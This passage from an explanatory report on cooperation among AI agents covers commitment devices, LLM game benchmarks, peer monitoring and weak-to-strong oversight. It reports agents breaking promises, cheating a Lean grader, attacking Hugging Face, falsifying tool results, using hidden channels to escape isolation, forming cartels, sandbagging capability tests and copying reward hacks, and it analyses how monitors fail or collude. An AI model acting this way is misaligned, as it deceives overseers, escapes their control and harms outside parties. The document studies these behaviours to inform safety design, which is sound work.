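*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler arrangement with neither payments nor a mediator's plan. Each agent proposes its own next action, sees what the others propose, and decides whether to commit. The proposals become binding only if everyone commits; otherwise, each agent chooses freely. If A and B both propose to cooperate and then commit, each gets 2. If B proposes to defect, A declines, because committing would give it 0. The researchers prove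 that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this game and that both players prefer it to the alternatives. In tests on agents that learn by trial and error, the scheme led to higher payoffs than reward-transfer contracts or a mediator. Those agents were not language models, and the simulated environment enforced every commitment.

### Six models in four dilemmas

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared contracts and mediation with repeated play and reputation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open-weight model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, which they counted as two models. They told each model to maximise its own points, and they replaced the action names with neutral labels to make the models less likely to recognise a textbook game.

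The four games were:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as A and B's cluster.
- A public goods game, in which each of three players can pay 1 into a pool. The pool grows by half and all three share it equally, so a player who pays in gets back only half of its own contribution.
- The Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each set a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Each seller therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to 2.
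- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest 4 more units with another. The second player's business multiplies the money by four, and that player decides whether to share the proceeds.

For contracts and mediation, each model designed and proposed a contract or a mediator. All the models then voted, and the winning proposal applied if the players accepted the contract or delegated to the mediator. In repeated play, the same players had a 0.8 probability of playing another round together. In the reputation games, partners changed every round and each model saw its new partner's recent record. A second version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

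Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers almost all of these mechanisms. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the game, such as mutual defection, then contracts and mediation can each sustain the preferred outcome. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can too, if the continuation probability is high enough. No player would gain by departing from the required strategies at any point, even after someone else had departed. The guarantee is weaker for the simpler version of reputation, because players may not want to carry out the punishments it relies on. The proofs all adapt the grim trigger. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

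The mechanisms are thus nearly equal in theory, but the models did far better with some than with others. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
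| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost all the time. Agents that behave this way resemble A and B, at least when they are told to maximise their own points.

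In the Prisoner's Dilemma, repetition did nearly as well as contracts, and in the trust game it did better than both contracts and mediation. The lead contracts have on average comes mostly from the public goods game. One likely reason is that a player who withholds its contribution to punish a free-rider also hurts the third player, whereas a contract can charge the free-rider alone. The case for a contract over simple repetition is therefore weaker than it looks from the averages for two agents that share a cluster every night, and stronger for three or more agents.

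The results for reputation are harder to explain. The models cooperated less when they had more information about a partner's history. They also cooperated less when further rounds were more likely, which in theory should encourage cooperation. And they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. In repeated play, changing the continuation probability between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference. That fits the theory, since these values are all above 0.5, the minimum for cooperation between two players who see every violation.

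The weaker models lost much of the potential gain from mediation. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 under mediation, while both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best option but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Bad proposals were less of a problem because a group needs only one good proposal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the contracts that models proposed would have made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. The share was 94% in the public goods game.

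A contract can raise the total payoff while leaving one party worse off. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation pays. Claude's figure is very uncertain (±0.62), but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

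### What happens when successful models spread

The averages above come from a population in which all six models are equally common. Tewolde and colleagues also used replicator dynamics to simulate users who switch to whichever model earns more. At each of 1,000 steps, a model's share of the population grew in proportion to e^(0.1 × payoff). A model that earned one point more than another therefore gained about 10% on it in that step.

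Without a mechanism, selection removed the remaining cooperators and average welfare fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, average welfare rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediation and with contracts it reached 1.00. The researchers could not run this calculation for reputation. Cooperation rose because selection removed models that misplayed the game. For example, once nearly every agent delegates to the mediator, an agent that defects gets 1 while the others get 2.

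So the same competitive pressure that destroys unconditional restraint can strengthen restraint under a contract or a mediator. But the models in this simulation didn't learn. It started with six models and added no others, whereas in an open market someone could build an agent to exploit a weakness in the usual contract terms. The payoffs it used are also rough, because the researchers ran each combination of game, mechanism and models only three times. They rely on totals over more than 50,000 decisions and don't claim that results for individual combinations are statistically significant. Even in the averages, the gap between mediation (0.70 ± 0.08) and contracts (0.80 ± 0.04) is not much larger than the uncertainty.

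A more serious limitation is that enforcement in *CoopEval* was perfect. Every payment went through, every mediator followed its published rule, and no model could delegate and then act independently. The experiment therefore shows that these models can design and use enforceable agreements, but not that anyone can enforce them on a real cluster.

### Promises that players could break

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares enforced contracts with unenforced promises. Its test, CT-Bench, is a two-player game on a board of 16 squares. Each player moves from the top-left corner to the bottom-right and gives up a chip of the matching colour for every square it enters. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the corners. A player that reaches the bottom-right corner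 scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't reach it scores nothing. If both take a shortest path, each scores 70.

The researchers used 80 boards. On 20 of them, each player could reach the goal with its own chips. On another 20, neither could finish without the other's help. On the remaining 40, red could finish alone but blue needed at least one red chip.

In the main version, players could not hand over chips in advance. Red might promise to pay for two of blue's moves in return for similar help, but red decided whether to pay when blue reached the square. A player that had already received help could therefore refuse to return it. The instructions encouraged this, since they began "You are a selfish agent who only cares about your own score."

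Each model played against a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 played each board five times, and the other models played each board once. The last column below shows the results with the most successful enforced contract.

| Model | Promises broken, no contract | Both players finish, no contract | Both players finish, enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 82% | 86% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 95% | 94% |
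| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% | 76% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 44% | 80% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 71% | 69% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 26% | 68% |

All six models had the same selfish instructions, so differences in training must account for much of the range from 1% to 94%. The figures count every promise a player failed to honour, including any it lacked the chips to keep. Broken promises weren't the only obstacle to finishing. GPT-4.1 kept about three-quarters of its promises, yet both copies finished in fewer than half of its games, while Scout broke more than half of its promises and finished much more often. The contract made a large difference to GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models and almost none to the other three.

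Wyse and colleagues also paired different models on the boards where each player needed the other. Haiku kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, which kept 81 of its 109 promises to Haiku. GPT-4.1 did badly by keeping its promises to Qwen-3-30B. When Qwen moved first, it kept 6 of its 102 promises while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of its 43, and Qwen averaged 51.5 points to GPT-4.1's 3.2. The enforced contract raised Qwen's average to 65.2 and GPT-4.1's to 48.5, so even the model that had been exploiting the other gained.

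### Three kinds of enforced contract

The researchers added three types of contract, which the players negotiated before the first move. A separate language model, the judge, recorded or interpreted the terms.

- In the coded contract, players agreed square by square who would pay for whom. The judge turned the agreement into structured data, both players approved it, and the game then transferred the chips automatically. A player that couldn't pay lost all its points.
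- The plain-language contract covered the same kind of agreement, but nobody converted it into code. The judge reread the whole negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement applied.
- In the points contract, each player offered up to 20 of its points to the other if it reached the goal. This gave each a stake in the other's success, but promises to pay for particular squares remained unenforced.

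| Agreement | Joint score, share of the maximum | Both players finish | Unequal boards on which both do better than alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises only | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| Points contract | 78% | 62% | 10% |
| Plain-language contract | 75% | 57% | 9% |
| Coded contract | 89% | 79% | 6% |

Only the coded contract clearly improved the joint score. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished 46% of the time under the plain-language contract, compared with 61% under no contract. Judging errors don't explain the difference, since the judge made only three mistakes in 1,155 approved moves. The two types of contract also covered about the same number of squares, slightly fewer than the players needed. Players under the coded contract made further deals to get the rest, while those under the plain-language contract proposed half as many and, when they declined to trade, cited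 the contract as the reason 94% of the time. They apparently treated an incomplete agreement as complete. An agreement between A and B that covered processors but not memory could fail in the same way.

Enforcement mattered less in a version of the game where players swapped chips on the spot. The joint score was 81% of the maximum with no contract, and the coded contract raised it only to 84%. The same type of contract added 12 percentage points when players promised to deliver later. This is what theory would predict, because neither side has to wait for the other to perform in a simultaneous exchange.

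Delay also lets a player defect once it no longer needs its partner. On some boards, one colour covers both squares next to the goal, so one player controls the other's second-to-last move. Players with this control broke 30% of their promises without a contract and 21% under the points contract, which gave them points if the other player finished.

### Boards where one player needs no help

On the 40 unequal boards, red had little to gain from cooperation and blue could not finish without it. With promises alone, no model found a deal that left both players better off than if they had never interacted. With contracts, models found such a deal on at most 10% of the boards.

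The coded contract raised blue's average score by 68%, while red's didn't change significantly. Red could have demanded more for its help, and Wyse and colleagues suggest it didn't because it would have had to work out at the same time both the contract's terms and the new route those terms opened up. About half of the coded contracts on these boards gave each player the same number of squares.

Bargaining over points was simpler, and red used its advantage there. On one board, a copy of GPT-4.1 playing red asked for 20 points in return for its help. Blue offered 5, and they settled on 18, with no points going to blue. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player stood to receive any points. Red also did better when both copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's position and chips, negotiating an average net gain of 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't.

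These results come from small groups of older models. Apart from the pairings with GPT-4.1, every model faced a copy of itself, which may make cooperation easier. Each game was also separate from the others, so no player had a reputation to protect.

### Plans to break a promise

In the ten-round games of *When Agents Lie*, models announced a move and then often made a different one. Shi and colleagues compared each model's private plan with its later announcement and found some evidence that these departures were deliberate. Most were already planned before the announcement, and in the conditions with the most deception, over 90% were.

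In the single-round games of *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, however, Shi and colleagues found that most of the models broke promises without ever stating that they were doing so. The two findings are compatible, because a model can plan one move and announce another without calling this a broken promise. They suggest that comparing a model's plan with its announcement would catch more violations than searching its reasoning for an admission, which would miss many. A's owner could make this comparison only with access to B's private reasoning, and only if B wrote its real plan there.

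In theory, talk alone doesn't change a self-interested player's incentive to defect, so Haiku's near-perfect record in CT-Bench is better than the theory predicts. B could rely on such a partner only if it knew in advance which model it was dealing with and how that model behaves in that game.

### A machine-checked handshake

Contracts and mediators work only if the software that enforces them follows its rules. In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras uses the proof assistant Lean to check a small commitment device, a wrapper through which every agent must act. Each agent tells the wrapper whether it will cooperate or defect, and this attestation is binding. The wrapper doesn't need to read the agents' code, so it could in principle work for language models.

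The proof applies to games with the payoff order of a Stag Hunt, in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator but cooperating alone is the worst result. The cluster would be such a game if defecting against a cooperator had a payoff of 1.5 instead of 3. Mutual cooperation would then already be an equilibrium, but A would expect to do better by cooperating only if it thought B's chance of cooperating was above 2/3. Two cautious agents could therefore both defect even if neither wanted to exploit the other.

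Ondras proves that, once every agent goes through the wrapper, attesting "cooperate" is never worse than attesting "defect" and is sometimes better. Mutual cooperation also becomes the only equilibrium for which no other outcome is better for everyone. For example, a wrapper could cooperate for both agents if both attest "cooperate" and defect for both otherwise. A's payoff from attesting "cooperate" is then 2 if B does the same and 1 if B doesn't, while its payoff from attesting "defect" is always 1. The results hold for two or more players, with equal or unequal payoffs.

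With a simple wrapper like this, the same arithmetic would work on the original cluster, but the published theorem doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma. The difference matters if an agent can get around the wrapper. In the Stag Hunt version, B would get only 1.5 by defecting against a cooperating A, less than the 2 it gets by staying, whereas on the original cluster it would get 3 by defecting.

A companion paper, *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, examines the proof's assumptions. An automatic test confirms that all 56 of its formal definitions and results rest only on Lean's standard axioms, and that no step is missing. The one outside assumption is that an attestation faithfully reflects what the agent intends. The code states this assumption explicitly and includes an example of an untruthful source that violates it. How to satisfy it for a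 real agent remains an open question. Ondras only sketches how trusted hardware and digital credentials might help, and hardware can more readily identify the software B runs than reveal what B intends.

### From perfect enforcement to a working contract

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* comes closer to showing how a contract could bind an agent that nobody trusts. Its gate, the Airlock, can check the agent's calls and also hold money and documents. In one example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip and a visa, and the Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee. The Airlock releases the fee only when the agency's agent proves that the hotel nights are booked and the consulate has granted the visa. The payment doesn't need the family's approval, and the family can't block it. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the fee.

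The Airlock checks each call before running it, so it can prevent a breach that compensation might not repair. Both parties use attestation to confirm which version of the software is running, so it doesn't matter who hosts it. Some terms need judgement, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these, the parties choose a particular model and prompt when they sign. The model's recorded verdict counts as the truth, so the agency's agent can't get a better rating by asking again.

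The guarantees hold for any agent, including a malicious one, but they depend on the proof checker, the Airlock's software and an accurate description of what each tool does. The Airlock enforces the contract as written, even if that isn't what the parties intended. So far the design covers one agent under one contract, but A and B would need a contract that binds them both. The Airlock would also have to be the only way either of them could reach the processors.

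## AI systems that watch one another

A contract between A and B needs someone to notice when either breaks it, and a gate such as the Airlock checks only the calls that pass through it. Agents that work side by side can observe more. They read the same files, use the same machines and work at the same speed, so they seem well suited to monitoring one another. How reliably they do this depends partly on whom the monitoring is supposed to protect.

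### Whose interests restraint protects

Suppose A and B stay out of each other's blocks, as they agreed, but both use processors that belong to a third company, C, without permission. A and B pass every check they run on each other. B can see what A is doing to C, but B loses nothing from it, and an investigation would probably end B's own use of C's processors too.

Collusion is cooperation among AI systems against the people or rules they are meant to serve. It relies on the same things as honest restraint: credible commitments, checks, and the threat of ending cooperation. An arrangement that makes systems A and B reliable partners therefore does not help a third party, C. B is a useful monitor for C only if A's violations also hurt B, if B's training makes it averse to such violations, or if someone rewards B for reporting them.

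### One hundred agents proving theorems

Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* on 3 September 2026. Kumari (2026) reports in *Can AI agents police each other?* that the study had 100 agents, running on the model Gemini 3.1 Pro, play researchers at a conference. They had 71 mathematical problems to prove in Lean and were told not to cheat. They could post on a public board, send private messages, complain to the organisers and read a shared library, which automatically received every proof that the grading software accepted.

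The run began at 11:18, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that let worthless proofs pass. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. The 100 agents fell into four groups:

- Nine ignored the rule and cheated.
- Five hesitated or refused at first, then cheated.
- 24 refused to cheat and opposed those who did.
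- 62 never noticed.

The cheat spread through the library, where agents looking for good technique found accepted fake proofs and copied them. It later spread through private messages too. Each problem closed permanently once the grader accepted a proof, so honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on. Some of the agents that changed their minds had seen cheats go unpunished and concluded that the warning in their instructions was a bluff.

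Nobody had told the agents to police each other. One of them, prover-beta, discovered the cheat after losing a difficult problem. It warned other agents privately, filed bug reports and refused to do more work until the organisers restored the integrity of the system. Another, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw, warned everyone on the public board, filed a report and left. Others demanded that the cheaters lose their credit and that the problems reopen. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed sound repairs to the grader.

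None of this stopped the cheating. The agents had no power to remove a fake proof, reopen a problem or penalise anyone, and no human was reading the complaints during the run. The agents also had very little time, because the group was now getting through a problem every 48 seconds on average, compared with every 92 seconds before the discovery.

Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheat, 24 opposed it and 14 used it, which is encouraging for a group that had no instructions to keep watch. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. But the cheating harmed the honest agents, who were competing for the same problems, so complaining served their own interests as well as the organisers'. The experiment can't show whether they would have reported a cheat that benefited everyone in the group. One agent also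 guessed that the problems were there to test for cheating, and an agent that suspects a test may behave better than usual.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had the opposite incentive, because they expected the violation to help the whole group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work in isolation on a cybersecurity benchmark. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was accelerating,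 over 90% took part.

The agents showed a good deal of restraint towards one another. They assigned owners to shared files and developed conventions for putting a step on hold or vetoing it. In one case a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a backup, but only the owner was supposed to write to that location. The teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and posted its copy when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate. After an accidental impersonation, at least 19 agents published keys so that others could check who had signed a message. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the others.

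These conventions did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when no veto came.

Hugging Face got very little of this consideration. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but such doubts rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues describe three exceptions:

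- One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it.
- Another decided not to use access that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it went on using stolen credentials.
- A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a restricted dataset. A peer vetoed the email as social engineering, and the agent obeyed.

In the last case, the group's own veto rule protected an outsider, so peer monitoring can protect outsiders even when the group is attacking someone else, but this was rare. In their search, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no easy way to report and did not look for one. A few instead raised their concerns on the message board, as if the group were the proper authority.

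A report might not have changed much. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents using an earlier improvised message board, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI dates the first unexpected communication among its agents to May.

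| | DeepMind's experiment | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Means of communication | Provided by the researchers | Improvised by the agents |
| Agents that took part in the violation | 14 of 100 | About 700 of the 1,200 on the board |
| Whom the violation hurt | The organisers and the honest agents | Hugging Face and OpenAI |
| Opposition | 24 agents | A few isolated refusals |
| Reports to humans | Several, unread during the run | None |

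The means of communication may not explain the difference, because almost everything else differed too. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. The agents most likely to object may never have seen it. Anderson also reports that OpenAI partly blames its training of agents to work under other agents' direction, which may have taught them to defer. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the four patterns of misalignment that OpenAI identified.

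### When a warning works

DeepMind's honest agents protested after the library had accepted the first fakes. Controlled experiments suggest that this timing matters a great deal. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. It could submit honest code that failed the test, report the test as faulty, or write code just to pass the test, which its instructions prohibited.

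When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. In Check Point's experiment, an agent similarly copied teammates that had opened a forbidden folder. Vaid also varied how the system and the honest teammates responded to the cheat.

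A chat message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and repeated the rule worked well unless the system had endorsed the cheat. After the warning, 82% of agents cheated when the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when it did not. A second warning reduced cheating further. With one cheat in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. But when an honest agent put a note in the record instead, above its own code, it made almost no difference.

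An AI reviewer rejected the cheat in 171 of 172 cases, but 34% of the agents that then saw it in the shared record cheated anyway, probably because the record still showed them code that passed the test. Publishing the cheats a monitor catches may therefore show other agents how to cheat. Vaid suggests removing rejected work from the record but has not tested this.

Opposition also has to reach the agents that haven't yet seen the cheat. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Each network included one persistent cheat and 64 honest agents. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, 30% of the other agents were cheating if the honest ones stayed silent, and 12% if they posted warnings. DeepMind's objectors lacked both advantages present in these experiments, because the grader had accepted the fakes and most of the group did not hear about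 the problem in time.

Every task in Vaid's experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, and the honest agents stood to lose nothing when a teammate cheated. The results are therefore better evidence of how agents copy each other than of whether they will report a partner when doing so would leave them worse off.

### Should agents have more contact or less?

DeepMind's researchers argue against cutting agents off from one another. The Indian Express quotes their view that agents without legitimate channels will set up unmonitored ones, so developers should provide channels that are structured, auditable and monitored. They also want groups of agents to have graduated sanctions, penalties that start small and increase with repeated violations. The idea comes from political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. On this view, the shared library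 was such a resource, and the agents lacked the institutions to look after it.

There is some evidence for the claim about hidden channels, because isolation has failed in practice at more than one company. Clark writes that in June 2026, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, although they were only supposed to read the internet. They used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

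One argument against more contact is that agents that know more about each other can collude more easily. Transparency made cooperation possible in Duclaux and colleagues' simulations, but nothing in the mathematics ensures that such cooperation benefits anyone else. Language models have also shown signs of collusion. Anderson reports that Claude models formed illegal cartels in a simulated business competition after Anthropic had trained them to resist exploitation by other agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed the training responsible.

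Anderson also warns that a group can be dangerous even if no member is, so a monitor assigned to one agent may detect nothing wrong. Failures may spread through a group quickly, because copies of one model tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. DeepMind's run is a partial counterexample. All 100 agents used the same model, but those that discovered the cheat split 24 to 14 over whether to use it.

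The two positions can be reconciled because they concern different readers. A and B can collude more easily when they can see each other, while C benefits when someone on its side can see both of them. If the owners route A and B's messages through a channel that C can read, A and B learn no more about each other than before, but they lose their privacy.

That protects C only if someone reads the channel and acts on what they find. The message boards in the Hugging Face case ran on OpenAI's own systems, and the company had an alert about one of them two weeks before the attack. Complaints from DeepMind's agents reached a channel set up to receive them, but no one looked at them. Both were human failures that more transparency among the agents would not have fixed.

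DeepMind's study also doesn't show that open channels reduce cheating. The library and the private messages carried the cheat as well as the warnings, and the published accounts describe no comparison run without them. The agents had no graduated sanctions to use, so the study didn't test that proposal. Whether sanctions worked would depend on who applied them. In DeepMind's group the objectors outnumbered the cheats, but on the message board over 90% of the active agents joined the attack. Letting that group penalise its members could have put pressure on the one agent that stayed out. A safer design would let agents flag a violation and briefly freeze the disputed work, but leave penalties to someone outside the group.

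### Monitors from different developers

If three monitors each miss a violation 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time, but if they are copies that make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20%. Anderson therefore recommends using monitors from a different model family than the agents they watch. He adds that one more AI grader will not solve the problem if bad behaviour still earns high rewards in training, because the agents will learn to hide the behaviour from the grader or collude with it.

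There is little evidence on mixed monitoring. Vaid's reviewer caught all but one of the cheats even though it was the same model as the agents it reviewed, so a shared model does not always make a monitor lenient. But that reviewer had nothing to gain from approving a cheat, and Vaid did not try a reviewer from another developer. He did test other models as workers. When they could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while every OpenAI model he tested became more likely to cheat. These results do not establish a stable difference between developers, because Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another 2026 study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

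Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' transcripts in their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The same model ran about 5% of the agents involved. When reading a transcript, it often adopted that agent's point of view, which may have made the agents' conduct look better than it was.

### Independent records

The same investigation is the best available test of what separate records add. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified. The cases the investigators found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but more careful falsification would have been harder to notice. They could also compare the transcripts with the contents of the message board. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had produced each one, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for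 well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

A log that the agents could not alter would have made this easier, but it would not have made the inquiry fully independent. War on the Rocks notes that OpenAI chose the period under investigation and supplied much of the data. Even if agents cannot alter a log, a company with an interest in its contents may still control it.

Correcting a shared record after a cheat has been accepted only partly stops agents from copying it. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. An independent check before acceptance would probably help more, and Vaid recommends hidden tests for this.

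### Rewards for reporting

None of these studies rewarded agents for reporting. Vaid's system rejected honest code for failing the faulty test, and DeepMind's objectors gave up time they could have spent on proofs.

In the cluster, a reward for reporting would have to exceed what the informant loses by it. Suppose C's processors are worth 1 a night to each of A and B for as long as both keep quiet, and that a report ends the arrangement for both. If B reports A tonight, it gives up the expected value of all later nights, δ/(1 − δ), so C must offer more than 4 when δ is 0.8 and more than 9 when δ is 0.9. The prospect of a long relationship, which helped A and B keep their agreement, also raises the reward needed to turn one of them into an informant. If C can confirm only half of all true reports and rewards only those, the reward has to be twice as large.

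C could save money by paying only the first agent to report. If B suspects that A is about to report, B can no longer keep its nightly gain by staying silent, so even a small reward is enough to make B report first. Mutual silence remains an equilibrium if the reward is below the threshold and A and B trust each other, so this works best on partners that already doubt each other. To avoid paying for false accusations, C also needs evidence that B could not have fabricated.

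## Whether a weaker system can check a stronger one

Evidence B could not have fabricated is hardest to get when B is much more capable than A. If A runs on a small model, and B writes better code, plans further ahead and knows more about security, A can still rely on checks that give the same answer whoever performs them. Other checks are only as reliable as A's ability to carry them out.

### Checks that need little ability

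A verifies a digital signature by running a short program that returns yes or no. The program works equally well for a small model and a large one. B's greater ability doesn't help it forge a signature unless it can steal the key or break the cryptography. The same is true of attestation reports and formal proofs, which A also checks by following a fixed procedure.

A can check B's evidence even when A could never have produced it. Suppose 60 jobs have to share ten processors and finish by 6 a.m., and B claims that they fit. There are 10⁶⁰ ways to assign the jobs, so A might never find one that works. But if B supplies a timetable, A can catch any error in it, however clever B is, just by confirming that every job appears once, no processor runs two jobs at the same time, and the last job ends by 6 a.m.

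Now suppose B proposes to give the backup program permission to restart jobs, move the backups to the middle of the night, and delete the logs each morning to save space. A can confirm that the cluster's rules allow each change. Together, though, the changes would let B interrupt A's jobs every night and leave no record. A can object only if it thinks of this use for them. No procedure lists every harmful combination, and a more capable B will find combinations that A would not.

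| Check | What A has to do | What changes if B is more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Signature or attestation report | Run a fixed program | Nothing, unless B can break the cryptography or the hardware |
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | Nothing, if A asked for a proof of the right rule |
| Behavioural test | Design situations that reveal B's conduct | B recognises more of the tests |
| Argument for a plan | Find the flaw | Flaws are harder to find |
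| Hidden purpose | Imagine what the plan could be for | B has more ways to hide it |

Deciding what to check is difficult even when the check itself is easy. A can easily verify a proof that B never starts jobs in A's block, but that proof doesn't rule out B restarting jobs already there.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) offers a model that helps explain the difference. It assumes that skill at a task stays flat until a system reaches some minimum level of general ability, then rises, and then levels off when further ability brings no benefit. They tested this on a game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1, 6, 11 and 16, so a simple program that moves first and follows this rule beats any opponent. Skill at checking a signature also levels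 off at a low level of general ability, which A can reach, but skill at judging B's purposes has no known limit.

### An ability can be hidden but not faked

If B solves a hard problem in front of A, A knows that B can solve it. If B fails, it may lack the ability or may have failed on purpose (sandbagging). Bergemann and colleagues build their theory on this asymmetry. In their model, a system can pass every test that a less capable system can pass, so it can pose as a weaker system but never as a stronger one. Economists call this partial verification because the evidence rules out some false claims but not others.

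A calculation shows how little a failed test may prove. Suppose one system in ten has a dangerous ability, and a system that has it fails the test on purpose with probability h. Systems without it always fail. After a failure, the probability that the system has the ability is

0.1h / (0.1h + 0.9).

This is 0 if no system sandbags, about 5% if h is 1/2, and 10% if h is 1. In the last case, the test gives A no new information. A pass is conclusive if B had no help from another system and had not seen the answers.

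Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models sandbagged, underperforming after they learned that a high score would lead to restrictions or to the removal of the ability being tested.

They also work out how sandbagging affects rules that set a system's permissions by its test results. In their example, the right action is a number θ that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the system can observe it. The owner wants the action θ, while the system prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. The system can't take any action above its ability, c, and the owner can forbid actions above a cap.

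The cap matters only when the system would like to exceed it, which happens when θ is greater than the cap minus b. In those cases θ averages (1 + cap − b)/2. The owner does best when the cap equals this average, which gives

cap = 1 − b.

A more biased system should therefore have a tighter cap. Suppose half of all systems are weak, with c = 0.7 and b = 0.1, and half are strong, with c = 1 and b = 0.4. An owner who could tell them apart would let the weak ones use their full 0.7 and cap the strong ones at 0.6. But if a low score leads to a cap of 0.7, the strong systems will score low. The owner can remove that incentive only by never giving a higher score a tighter cap. The best remaining choice is to cap every system at 0.7, which requires no test.

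Bergemann and colleagues prove that whenever bias rises with ability, testing gives the owner no more than a single well-chosen cap would. If bias falls with ability, the owner does as well as if it knew everything, because strong systems gain by revealing their strength and weak ones can't imitate them. So the usefulness of a capability test depends on whether more capable systems are also better aligned, which the test doesn't measure.

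The model assumes that systems choose their scores with later permissions in mind, which not every system will do. The result is still a reason to avoid permission rules that reward failure.

### Agreements that cap capability

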